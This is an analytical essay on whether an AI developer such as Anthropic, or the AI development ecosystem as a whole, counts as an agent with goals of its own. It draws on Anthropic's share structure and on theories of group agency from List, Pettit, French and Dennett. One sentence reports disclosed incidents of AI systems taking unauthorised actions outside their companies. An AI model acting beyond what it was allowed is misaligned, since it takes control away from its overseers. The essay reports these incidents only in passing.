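# When an AI developer, or the AI development ecosystem, counts as an agent with goals of its own

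## Two candidates for agency, and the terms needed to judge them

Group agency is the idea, from philosophy and the social sciences, that an organised collective such as a firm, a court or a state can have beliefs and goals of its own, beyond those of its members, and act on them. Economists rely on something like this idea when they model a firm as a single profit-maximiser, as do international relations scholars when they model the Cold War as a game between two rational players. People similarly say that an AI company "wants" to win, or that the AI race "wants" to continue. These remarks may be literally true or only shorthand for what particular people want, and the answer may differ between the company and the race.

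There are two candidates for agency. One is the lab-plus-model system, which is a single AI developer together with the models it trains and runs. The other is the AI development ecosystem, which includes the competing developers and the investors, chip makers, customers and governments whose choices drive them. An argument that shows a company is an agent may not show that the ecosystem is one, so it helps to have a concrete picture of each.

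### A developer and its models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented example because it had to disclose who controls it before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

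Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that control of the company depends on five classes of stock, only one of which was for sale. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) used the final prospectus to work out what the classes mean for the seven-seat board.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Claim on profits |
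| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, which elects three directors | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
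| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, on general matters | Yes |

The founders can thus fill three board seats by themselves. The trust fills the other four, and the trustees choose their own successors. Board and executive roles overlap, since Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. His reading of the rules has not yet been tested. Safety researchers have no class of their own. They vote only as employees, and any further influence comes from their work and their ability to persuade executives. Founder control has precedents at Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies, but Anthropic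 describes its structure as novel, and other developers may divide power differently.

The models do a large and growing part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that its AI agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Nolan (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who heads the coding tool Claude Code, as saying in January that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI. Since the later count is lower, Cherny's remark is better taken as an impression.

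The share of code an AI writes is a poor guide to who decides what the code is for. Anthropic published a more relevant measure in September, when it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026). Anthropic chose both the word "leads" and the method of measurement. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company released the figure with three measurements of the pace of AI development, and it intends to publish such measures regularly. Taken at face value, the figure means that Claude does not lead about three quarters of the work. Anthropic also said in June that it had no system able to design and develop its own successor without people.

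### The ecosystem around the developers

Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers show how outside forces can constrain a developer. The company has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure. By Zinner's account, about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. A firm with bills this large has to keep finding customers and investors, even if its directors would prefer otherwise.

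Several suppliers are also owners. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public offering. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay the rent on that equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of its shares. Google competes with Anthropic in building models, sells it computing capacity and holds 13.4% of its stock; Amazon holds 14.6%. All these shares are Class N, which carry no general vote. The suppliers' leverage comes from contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on financing, which chip deliveries unlock payments, and what happens if rent goes unpaid. Zinner rightly adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

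Rivals also shape a developer's choices. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Governments make up the rest of the ecosystem, as regulators, customers and testers. For instance, the UK's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities.

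The AI development ecosystem has no charter, board, officers or authorised spokesperson. Its boundary is also hard to draw, because one firm can be another's competitor, supplier and shareholder at once. Whether these facts rule out agency depends on what agency requires.

### What an agent is

The philosopher Christian List has given the definition that suits both candidates best, since List intends it to cover people, animals, machines and organisations alike. According to List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent is an entity, within some environment, that meets at least three conditions:

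1. It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
2. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
3. It can act on its surroundings in the light of both kinds of state, and so pursue its goals in keeping with its beliefs.

A robot illustrates the conditions, and List and the philosopher Philip Pettit also used one as their motivating example of an agent in their book on group agency. Suppose a robot scans the floor of a room, rolls to any can it detects and carries the can to a bin. One state inside the robot registers where the cans are, and changes when somebody moves one. Another state sets the robot's goal, which is to get the cans into the bin. The two states together guide the wheels and gripper, so the robot turns left for a can on the left and goes round a chair in its way. They also explain its mistakes.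 If its sensors register a white mug as a can, the robot puts the mug in the bin. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a slope also ends up in a predictable place, but nothing in the ball registers its position or corrects its course.

The standard for agency is deliberately low. The robot can meet it without feeling anything or having a view on why cans belong in bins. Agents can be simple or complex, and adult humans, who have emotions and can reason about right and wrong, far exceed the minimum.

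"AI agent" also has a narrower meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) applies the term to artificial systems that can take increasingly complex goal-directed action across several domains with limited external control. It grades these systems by autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A company may run thousands of AI agents without itself being an agent, and philosophers ascribed agency to companies long before any company had such software.

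### Collections, joint actions, group agents and responsible agents

When people talk loosely about what "the industry" or "the lab" is doing, they can mean any of four different things. The first is a mere collection, such as the pedestrians on a street at a given moment. Each pedestrian is going somewhere, but ascribing a goal to all of them together would explain nothing further.

Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good are both engaged in joint action. They coordinate, may share an intention, and together achieve something none could achieve alone. On List's account, the agents in both cases are still the individual people. Joint action can help to create a group agent, but it is not enough to create one.

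A group agent is an organised collective that itself meets the three conditions. List's examples are firms, courts, universities and states. A company whose members disagree about its direction can still count as one agent, as long as an observer has to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

For an agent to also be responsible, List requires that it can judge what is right and wrong in its choices and respond to those judgments, that it has or can reasonably get the information it needs to make them, and that it controls which option it takes. Many animals and the can-collecting robot are agents that don't meet these requirements. A company might therefore have goals of its own without being an appropriate target of blame.

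Legal status is another separate matter. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes moral agency from legal agency and treats the corporation, which owns property, makes contracts, and sues in its own name, as the standard non-human legal agent. Lawmakers can give that status to anything they think capable of holding rights or duties, so the fact that Anthropic is a corporation doesn't settle whether it has beliefs and goals in List's sense.

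### Collective intentionality and supervenience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) defines collective intentionality as "the power of minds to be jointly directed" at objects, facts, goals or values. "Intentionality" here means the way a mental state is about something, and intentions are only one variety of it. Two people can each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and know of each other's plans, without intending to visit it together. Likewise, two developers that each intend to build the strongest model, and know this of each other, do not thereby share an intention, although a developer and a chip maker that plan a data centre together may well share one. Philosophers disagree about what else a shared intention requires. Most accept that it is more than a sum of individual intentions, but most also accept that every intention a person has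 is that person's own, and these two claims are in tension. As Fourie summarises the main proposals, John Searle holds that "we-intentions" do not reduce to individual intentions and mutual beliefs, Michael Bratman builds shared agency out of individual plans that interlock, and Margaret Gilbert appeals to a joint commitment that binds the parties into a "plural subject". On many of these accounts, a shared intention still belongs to the people who share it, and no further agent comes into being.

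Facts about a group supervene on facts about its members if the group could not differ without a difference in the members or in how they fit together. In a committee of three that decides by majority, for example, the three votes and the voting rule fix the verdict. Supervenience lets defenders of group agency avoid positing a group spirit that exists independently of the members, but it does not imply that a group's attitudes merely repeat those of its members. It also differs from causation. Parents do much to make their adult children who they are, but a grown child's beliefs do not supervene on the parents' beliefs. List draws the same contrast for AI systems, saying that designers and operators influence such a system causally but are not parts of it in the way that members are parts of a committee. If that is right, a complete description of Anthropic's staff would leave some facts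 about Claude unsettled, and an account of the lab-plus-model system has to count the models separately.

### Four positions and what depends on them

There are four main positions. The first is that a company can be an agent in its own right because it has what the philosopher Peter French called an internal decision structure, which turns individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision. The second, from Daniel Dennett, is that something is an agent if people can usefully and extensively predict it by treating it as one. In principle, this could include a race as well as a company. The third is that the race is an "agent-agnostic process", the AI researcher Andrew Critch's term for a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. The fourth is that actions always originate in individual people, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if"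 sense. Fourie considers Manuel Velasquez the leading spokesman for this view.

The choice between the two candidates affects who can be blamed when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their systems took unauthorised actions outside the companies. Fourie observes that nobody has attributed these actions to a particular agent, whether the company as a whole or the developers who set up the tests.

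It also affects prediction. If a company has goals of its own, an outsider can expect it to keep pursuing them under a new chief executive and to look for another way to achieve them when one is blocked. If the race is a process that continues regardless of who takes part, one developer's withdrawal should change little.

Regulators face the same choice in practice. A regulator can question a company, fine it, or make its licence depend on how it reaches decisions. An ecosystem has no office that could answer a regulator's questions. If the ecosystem is not an agent, the regulator has to try to change the conditions under which its members make decisions, such as the supply of chips, the terms of finance and the agreements between states.

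## The case that an organised company can be an agent

Some philosophers think that remarks about what a company wants can be literally true. They argue that many people can form a single agent if they are organised in the right way, and that economists, lawyers and political scientists have good reason to treat some organisations as agents. They don't suppose that a company has a mind separate from its staff.

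### How people's acts become a company's acts

In *Corporate Moral Agency*, French distinguishes two things people mean when they call someone responsible. They may mean only that the person caused an event, or they may mean that the person has to answer for it, usually because of an existing relationship such as a promise, a contract or an appointment. French thinks nobody has to answer for an event in this way unless they brought it about intentionally. A company can therefore be accountable only if it can act intentionally and its acts are more than the acts of particular people inside it.

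French argues that companies meet this condition because they have a corporate internal decision structure. One part is an organisation chart, which sets out the company's positions and the power of each. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some of these rules cover procedure, such as whose approval a decision needs. Others require the decision to carry out the company's general policy, or "basic belief", which French warns against confusing with its public image. He compares the structure to chess. The positions on the chart correspond to the pieces and the rules fix how each piece may move, but a game is more than the movement of any one piece.

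Suppose a developer's safety team reports its test results, a committee recommends releasing a new model, and the chief executive signs the approval. On French's account, this event can be correctly described both as the chief executive signing a document and as the company releasing a model. Their reasons can differ. The chief executive may have signed to earn a bonus, while the company released the model because it judged the model safe enough and wanted the revenue. When an act carries out established policy, French holds that its cause is "a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief". But if an engineer secretly posts the model online, the company has not released it, because no rule makes the engineer's act a company decision.

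Anthropic easily passes this test because it has a charter, a board and officers. The ecosystem clearly fails it, because no organisational chart covers Google, Nvidia, the investors and the governments together, and no rule could make a decision by one of them count as a decision by all.

A company's official structure may not match how it makes decisions, however. Executives sometimes decide first and consult the committee afterwards. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the seven board seats, yet Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company. French's account still works if "structure" means the procedures people actually follow, but then an outsider can't establish a company's reasons by reading its charter. The requirement that an act fit company policy raises a similar problem. If the written policy were the standard, a company could disown any reckless act by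 pointing to its handbook. French's distinction between basic belief and public image suggests a better standard, namely the policy the company's decisions regularly carry out.

French argues that corporations are "full-fledged moral persons", with the rights and duties of that status. This is a much stronger conclusion than this section needs. A decision structure could give a company beliefs and goals without giving it rights, just as a can-collecting robot has goals but no rights.

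### Whether social scientists can do without the company

A sceptic could accept everything French says about charts and rules and still treat "the company wanted the revenue" as a figure of speech. List takes this possibility seriously. The statement that Microsoft intends to increase its profits, for example, might be shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend. His reply is an argument with two premises:

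1. To make sense of how certain organised collectives behave, we have to ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.
3. We therefore have a provisional justification for believing that these collectives really are agents.

The first premise is about social science, where scholars apply the same models of rational choice to firms and states as to people. List even suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does.

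The second premise comes from the naturalistic ontological attitude, a general view about how to find out what exists. According to this view, we should believe in the things that our best scientific theories of a subject require. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain phenomena without them. This justification is provisional, because scientists may revise the theory or find a special reason to doubt it.

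How strong the first premise is depends on what "have to" means. With unlimited time and access, a historian could perhaps trace every decision at Anthropic to particular emails, meetings and motives. But an explanation that mentions only individuals would leave out why different people would do the same thing. For example, Anthropic has to pay bills over the coming year that no employee owes, and if the whole finance department resigned, its replacements would try to raise the same sum. This example doesn't settle the matter, because a critic can say that the replacements are responding to the company's debts and their own job descriptions, neither of which is a goal of the company.

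The second premise is more vulnerable, because scientists often rely on idealisations that they don't believe. Macroeconomists, for instance, sometimes model all the households in a country as a single "representative" household that plans its spending, though none of them thinks this household exists. The profit-maximising firm is an idealisation too. List can answer that the representative household is merely convenient, but the line between convenient and indispensable is hard to draw in practice. His own definition of agency gives him a better answer. He holds that success in interpreting something as an agent is evidence of agency, but that agency itself requires actual representations and goals. The representative household has nothing that plays these roles, while a developer has plausible candidates for both. Its forecasts and test reports describe how things stand, its budgets and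 product plans set out what it is trying to achieve, and staff change what they do when either changes.

List limits the argument to groups whose behaviour we can't explain without treating the group as an agent, so it does not cover pedestrians, strikers or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good.

The AI race meets this standard poorly. A social scientist would naturally model the race as a contest among several players, each responding to what it expects the others to do. Scholars who model the Cold War as a game include two players and do not count the Cold War itself as a third. Their method supports treating developers and states as agents. It would support treating the ecosystem as an agent only if some feature of the race could not be explained by the players and their situation.

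### Goals that survive changes of people and circumstances

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) observes that an agent must do more than pursue a goal. It needs situational robustness, which means that it keeps pursuing its goal in significantly different situations and changes its behaviour to suit each one. A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but it copes only with changes in the sun's angle, so Pettit finds it implausible to call the plant an agent. A group agent also needs internal robustness, which means that it keeps adjusting its attitudes and actions in an orderly way when its members change their minds or are replaced.

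Pettit illustrates the difference with some people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can save the child alone, so they form a human chain and pull the child out. They have acted together, and may well have shared an intention. But nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with. The bathers had a plan for one rescue, whereas a corporation, a church or a club has what Pettit describes as a plan for making plans, meaning standing procedures for deciding what to do across a range of situations.

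A developer has procedures of this kind. If its main chip supplier fails to deliver, particular people are responsible for finding another, others can approve the extra cost, and a list of priorities determines which projects wait. If the head of research leaves, the successor takes over a budget and a set of unfinished projects. Anthropic's rules also provide for replacing directors and trustees. Internal robustness is harder to confirm at a developer whose founders have always run it, because nobody has seen how it behaves without them.

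The ecosystem also appears to be robust. If one developer closed, its rivals would probably hire its staff and win its customers. If chips became scarce, developers would look for ways to train models with fewer of them. In either case, work on more capable models would continue. Robustness alone therefore gives some reason to call the ecosystem an agent, so something else must distinguish it from a single developer.

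### The market and the blocked ambulance

For Pettit, the difference is conversability. A group is conversable if it can state its attitudes through authorised speakers, respond when others challenge it on them, and live up to them. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are conversable agents and are therefore fit to bear responsibility for what they do.

Pettit explains why speech matters so much with a dilemma about groups that we know only by their outward behaviour. If a group's members reliably produce a certain result, although nobody ever speaks for the group, either the members' own aims explain that result or they don't.

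The aims of individuals can be enough to explain a robust pattern. In a competitive market, prices tend to return to the level at which buyers want as much as sellers offer. This happens with different traders and after many kinds of disturbance, so the pattern is robust both internally and situationally. But it follows from many traders each looking for a good deal, and saying that the market also wants prices to settle adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, when heavy traffic blocks an ambulance, other drivers on the same road would have blocked it too, but each driver only wants to get somewhere, and the traffic has no aim of stopping the ambulance.

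If the members' own aims don't explain the result, some of them must be doing things because the group's goal requires it. To do that, they need some idea of what the goal is and what it requires of each of them. They need to get this information from a common source, namely statements made in the group's name, and to treat those statements as binding. Outsiders can then question such a group as well as observe its behaviour.

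If the dilemma holds, there are no silent group agents among human beings. The ecosystem looks much like the market. Investors want returns, chip makers want sales, developers want to beat their rivals, and governments don't want to fall behind. Together these aims seem enough to explain why the race continues when one participant drops out.

### Who speaks for a developer, and who goes along

Pettit takes his account of how a group gets a voice from Thomas Hobbes. In the simplest case, the members let one person speak for all of them. That person states what the group seeks and believes, updates these attitudes when circumstances change, and assigns the members their tasks, either directly or, for routine matters, through standing procedures. According to *Five elements of group agency*, the speaker's statement gives the group an attitude it did not already have, because the members are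 prepared to act accordingly.

Pettit concedes that in Hobbes's simple case, a group under one dictator, the group might really be a single powerful individual whom others have agreed to serve. Similarly, if one founder fully controlled an AI developer, the developer's "goals" might just be the founder's. Anthropic is further from this case, since seven founders, a trust and the public shareholders all help choose the board. When several people have to produce a single position, they can't always do so by counting votes on each issue, because the results may contradict one another. Pettit concludes that they have to revise some of the results to reach a group position. That position may include a judgment that most of them had rejected, which gives Pettit a reason to say that the group has a mind of its own.

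The members also have to go along with what the voice requires, but Pettit sets this requirement low. They need only know that their work contributes to what the group does. They need not want that result, just as a mountaineer may knowingly risk injury without wanting to be injured. Nor do they need an acceptable alternative, so a worker who takes a badly paid job to avoid starvation is still a member of the firm. A safety researcher who argues against releasing a model, loses the argument and then completes the remaining tests is therefore playing a full part in the company's decision. Cases like this are good evidence for group agency, because the researcher's own view of the release would predict different behaviour. They also show that the company's voice depends on its staff, since announcing a decision would not settle what the company does if enough of them refused.

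The last element is the capacity for commitment. Someone who reports an intention and then fails to act on it has two excuses: "I was wrong about what I intended" and "I changed my mind". Pettit uses "avow" for speaking in a way that gives up the first excuse, and "pledge" for speaking in a way that gives up both. A company's authorised statements are always at least avowals, because the statement creates the intention and the company can't claim to have misread it. The company can also make a pledge when it has enough to gain from being reliable. A developer that publishes a policy on testing its models has avowed an intention, and whether it has pledged one depends on the wording. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers are clearer pledges, since other firms plan around them and a change of mind would be no defence.

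The ecosystem has many speakers, but none has authority over the rest. If the head of one developer announces that the industry will slow down and it does not, that person has made a bad prediction, but nobody has broken a promise. A joint statement by several developers binds, at most, those who sign it. A chip maker's executives may know that their sales keep the race going, and Pettit requires only this kind of knowing acquiescence from a group's members. But the ecosystem has no procedure that assigns the executives a part in the race and sets out what that part requires. Companies and governments could create one by giving some body the power to set limits for all of them and then following its decisions. They might then form a group agent that does not exist today.

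### Whether conversability is too strict

One could object that Pettit's definition of an agent rules out the ecosystem in advance. If an agent must be able to make statements and answer challenges, then no group unlike a human being can count as one, however purposeful its behaviour.

Pettit's position is less restrictive than that. *Five elements of group agency* accepts ant colonies and beehives as group agents, though no ant speaks for the colony. It also says that, strictly speaking, a group agent could form without the capacity for commitment, as long as it had flexibility, the members' acquiescence and a voice to guide them. The requirement for a voice applies to human groups because, according to Pettit, people regard whatever they do for a group as their own action, which others can blame them for or ask them to justify, and not as a reflex. Unlike bees, they can't come to serve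 a group's purposes through a mechanism that works without their awareness. Pettit presents this as an assumption.

The assumption is open to question. People can act deliberately and still contribute to a pattern they don't have in mind, as traders in a market do. Pettit would reply that the traders' own aims explain the pattern, so the market is not an agent. But the dispositions of individual ants explain what a colony does in much the same way, and Pettit counts the colony as an agent. So being explained by its parts can't be enough to show that the market isn't one.

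A more promising difference is how the parts came to behave as they do. Ants have dispositions that serve the colony because colonies with such ants survived and reproduced. Nothing similar has fitted the traders' aims to the needs of the market. Competition does shape AI developers, since those that can't raise money disappear, but it favours traits that help the developer rather than the ecosystem as a whole. There is no population of rival ecosystems for selection to act on, unless one counts the American and Chinese industries separately. So the ecosystem probably isn't a hive either. Evidence that investors or governments were systematically reshaping developers to serve a single end would be a reason to reconsider this conclusion.

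Pettit's assumption also concerns people, but software does a growing part of a developer's work. List describes group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware, and expects technology to blur the boundary between the two. A system made up of a lab and its models would run on both. If models came to make most of a company's decisions, its behaviour might depend less on human acquiescence and more on how the models' dispositions fit together. Conversability would then be a less reliable sign of what the company was pursuing. Its presence would still be strong evidence of agency, but its absence would be weaker evidence against agency than it is now.

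Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, rejects both French's and Pettit's arguments and holds that, even if some groups are moral agents, the corporation is not. Strudler's argument concerns moral agency, so a developer could still have goals in the minimal sense. But the distinction between a group and a corporation is useful for identifying which agent a developer might contain. Pettit counts shareholders among a corporation's members, but most of Anthropic's public shareholders will never help to form its plans. The best candidate for agency at a developer is the organised body of directors, executives and staff, perhaps together with the models, and this body need not have the same boundary as the legal corporation.

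### When a company breaks its word

Conversable groups have to live up to what they say. AI companies do not always keep their published commitments, but that does not automatically disqualify them from being agents. People break promises and are still agents, and Pettit expects any agent that makes commitments to fail at some of them and to owe an apology or an excuse. Whether a company qualifies depends on how its words and conduct are connected.

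Suppose a developer has promised to complete certain tests before each release. If it skips a test, admits the failure when outsiders complain and changes its procedures, it has broken its word but still passes Pettit's test, because the promise gave others grounds to complain and the complaint changed what the developer did. Suppose instead that it announces before a release that it has dropped the requirement. This is an ordinary change of mind if the developer had only avowed an intention to test, but if it had pledged to test, it has broken the pledge, and giving notice does not excuse it. Only an agent could change its mind or break a pledge.

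The difficult case is a developer whose safety policy never affects what anyone in the company does. On Pettit's account, a statement creates a group attitude only because members are ready to act on it, so this developer never had the intention it published. It may still be an agent with different goals. If its board approves budgets that always put speed first, and managers carry them out whether or not they agree, then the company's goals are the ones its budgets put into effect. French's warning about public image supports the same conclusion. But if no internal policy guides the staff either, and each executive pursues a bonus or a reputation, the company has become more like a market, and its "goals" only summarise what those executives want. To tell these cases apart, an outsider has to compare the published policy with budgets, promotions and release decisions, and find out what happens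 when an employee cites the policy to object.

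## The case that whatever is best predicted as an agent is one

Pettit thinks that outward behaviour alone is never enough to make a human group an agent, but Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that anything with the right kind of behaviour is one. Dennett's view offers the best chance of defending the claim that the AI race itself has goals, because it allows a system to be an agent without a charter, a board or a spokesperson.

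### Predicting things by their beliefs and goals

Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to calculate its movements from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second is to assume that it works as its designers intended, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. The third, the "intentional stance", is to treat it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

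This strategy works on people. It can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy next, but it rules out most of the options. More controversially, Dennett claims that any system really has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably in a wide range of cases. On his view, there is no further question about whether it only behaves as if it had them.

On Dennett's view, agency doesn't depend on how little the observer knows. People are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. In an example he credits to Robert Nozick, Martians know enough physics to predict human affairs particle by particle. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares, the Martians foresee every movement of the fingers and vocal cords without mentioning a belief. Dennett argues that they would still miss a real pattern, because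 many other movements, by many other brokers, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

Another worry is that the strategy works on everything. Suppose we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett answers that this prediction tells us nothing new, because we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its "beliefs" to fit. The claim that the AI race "wants to continue" is no better if its only evidence is that the race has continued. To be informative, the claim would have to yield predictions that could turn out false and that nobody would have made otherwise.

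*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Observers can reasonably disagree about which description to use. One gambler might bet on the next dot with a simple rule that often fails, and another with a complicated rule that seldom does, but if both get rich, both have found a real pattern.

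Someone who accepts this account can attribute goals to both the ecosystem and the developers within it. "The ecosystem pursues more capable models" might be shorter than a list of what each developer, investor and government wants, but lead to more errors. Using the short description would be justified only if it saved a lot of work and the errors were tolerable.

### From individuals to groups

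The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen did the most to extend Dennett's criterion to organisations. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, Tollefsen (2002) argued that certain groups are literally intentional agents and that social scientists have good reason to explain events by groups' attitudes. Ritchie sets out the argument in *Groups as Agents*, a review of Tollefsen's later book of the same name. We interpret groups by the same rules as individuals, assuming that they are rational and ascribing the attitudes that a rational agent in their position ought to have. If this lets us explain and predict what they do, the assumption is justified. For example, an analyst might predict how the Ford Motor Company will respond to higher petrol prices without considering what its individual managers do.

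Tollefsen's book concentrates on structured groups that have decision procedures and outlast their members, but its criterion does not require those features, so an ecosystem could in principle qualify. Ritchie points out that the argument depends on interpretivism, the view that to be an agent is to be successfully interpretable as one, and that the book does not defend this view. It also leaves open who the interpreter is. Ordinary observers make mistakes and disagree, so the view seems to need an idealised interpreter who does neither.

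In *Two theories of group agency*, Strohmaier (2019) gives this interpreter access to all the facts about a group's outward behaviour but none about its internal workings. The line between the two is hard to draw because a group has no physical boundary like a skull. Strohmaier suggests that a member's act counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. A developer's outward behaviour would then include its staff selling a subscription, but not their arguing in a meeting.

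This is a problem for the ecosystem but not for a single developer. The ecosystem includes customers, investors, suppliers and governments, so sales, loans, chip deliveries and new regulations are internal to it. Only its effects on everyone and everything else, such as the electricity it consumes, are external, and that leaves much less behaviour to predict. An interpreter could draw the boundary around the developers alone, but would then exclude the investors and governments whose choices help drive the race.

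Strohmaier also argues that outward behaviour can't always show which group has an intention. Suppose the same five people make up a developer's safety committee and its ethics committee. Meeting as the safety committee, they decide to delay a release, and then they delay it. An outsider who sees them act can't tell which committee intended the delay, although the five people know. Strohmaier concludes that group attitudes depend on internal states with the right causes and effects. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, keeps the interpretive approach but rejects treating the group as a black box. Corver argues that the main evidence for what a group intends should be the attitudes of the members who take part in its internal processes. On this view, a developer's minutes and internal messages would be better evidence of its goals than its releases.

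List has a more basic objection, since he treats successful interpretation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. This partly departs from his earlier book with Pettit, which endorsed Dennett's stance. The two views often agree in practice, and Dennett's thermostat example shows why. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are barely about heat. If it could also see people shivering, learn that it was in Winnipeg in December and shop around for fuel, it would be very hard to use for anything else. Dennett infers that anything predictable in such varied ways must have a rich internal organisation, and such a system would probably meet List's standard too.

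Dennett and List could still disagree about the ecosystem. Dennett allows that order can emerge from the combined effect of many small events, with no single orderly process behind it. If the AI race behaved in a goal-directed way for this reason, Dennett could accept the goal as real. List would want to know what in the ecosystem represents the goal, and whether the ecosystem's members would act differently if that representation changed.

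### A mathematical version of the test

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalize the predictive view in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of them has. Like Tollefsen, they count a group as an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed gives correct predictions of what it does, but they also require those predictions to hold when somebody interferes with the group.

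The starting point is a causal game, a diagram of a strategic situation with nodes for decisions, chance events and payoffs, and arrows that show what affects what. Each node has a "mechanism", the rule that determines how it responds to the nodes feeding into it. The mechanism of a decision is a strategy. Strategies can depend on one another and on the mechanisms of the other nodes, so the diagram also represents what each player would do if the rest of the game changed. A solution of the game is a set of mutually consistent mechanisms, such as a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

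Jørgensen and colleagues define agency relative to a standard of rationality and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Their main standard is best response. A strategy is a best response in a context if no other strategy would give higher expected utility while everything else in that context stays the same. By this standard, a decision-maker is an agent with a given utility function if its strategy is a best response under that function in every possible context.

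The other ingredient is abstraction, which specifies when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. The modeller matches each variable in the simple model to one or more variables in the detailed model. A first rule, τ, translates the values of the detailed variables into simple ones. A second rule, ω, translates interventions, which are changes that someone makes to the mechanisms. There are then two ways to predict the effect of an intervention y:

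1. Make the change in the detailed model, solve it, and translate the result with τ.
2. Translate the change with ω, make it in the simple model, and solve that.

The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if two calculations give the same probabilities for every intervention y that ω covers. One applies y in the detailed model and translates the result with τ, and the other translates y with ω and applies it in the simple model. In symbols, P(τ(V) | y) = P(V* | ω(y)), where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones. Several agents form a collective agent if a model that replaces them with one agent passes this test. Fitting past data tests only the case in which nobody intervenes.

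### An actor, a critic and two people with the same goal

The first example is a common design for software that learns by trial and error. An "actor" chooses actions, and a "critic" predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, and the critic's score rises as its error shrinks. Neither part aims at the reward itself, yet it seems natural to describe the pair as seeking it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is correct for a simple version with two actions and two possible states of the surroundings.

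To see how the proof works, suppose that state 1 brings a reward with probability 0.9 and state 0 with probability 0.2. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.6, and action 0 does so with probability 0.3. An accurate critic scores action 1 at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and action 0 at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the actor chooses action 1. A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same. If an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities, the scores become 0.48 and 0.69, and the actor switches to action 0. The single agent would switch too, and their choices match whatever the probabilities are. The result also explains why the actor and critic together have an incentive to influence the state of their surroundings, which a standard analysis of each part separately does not show.

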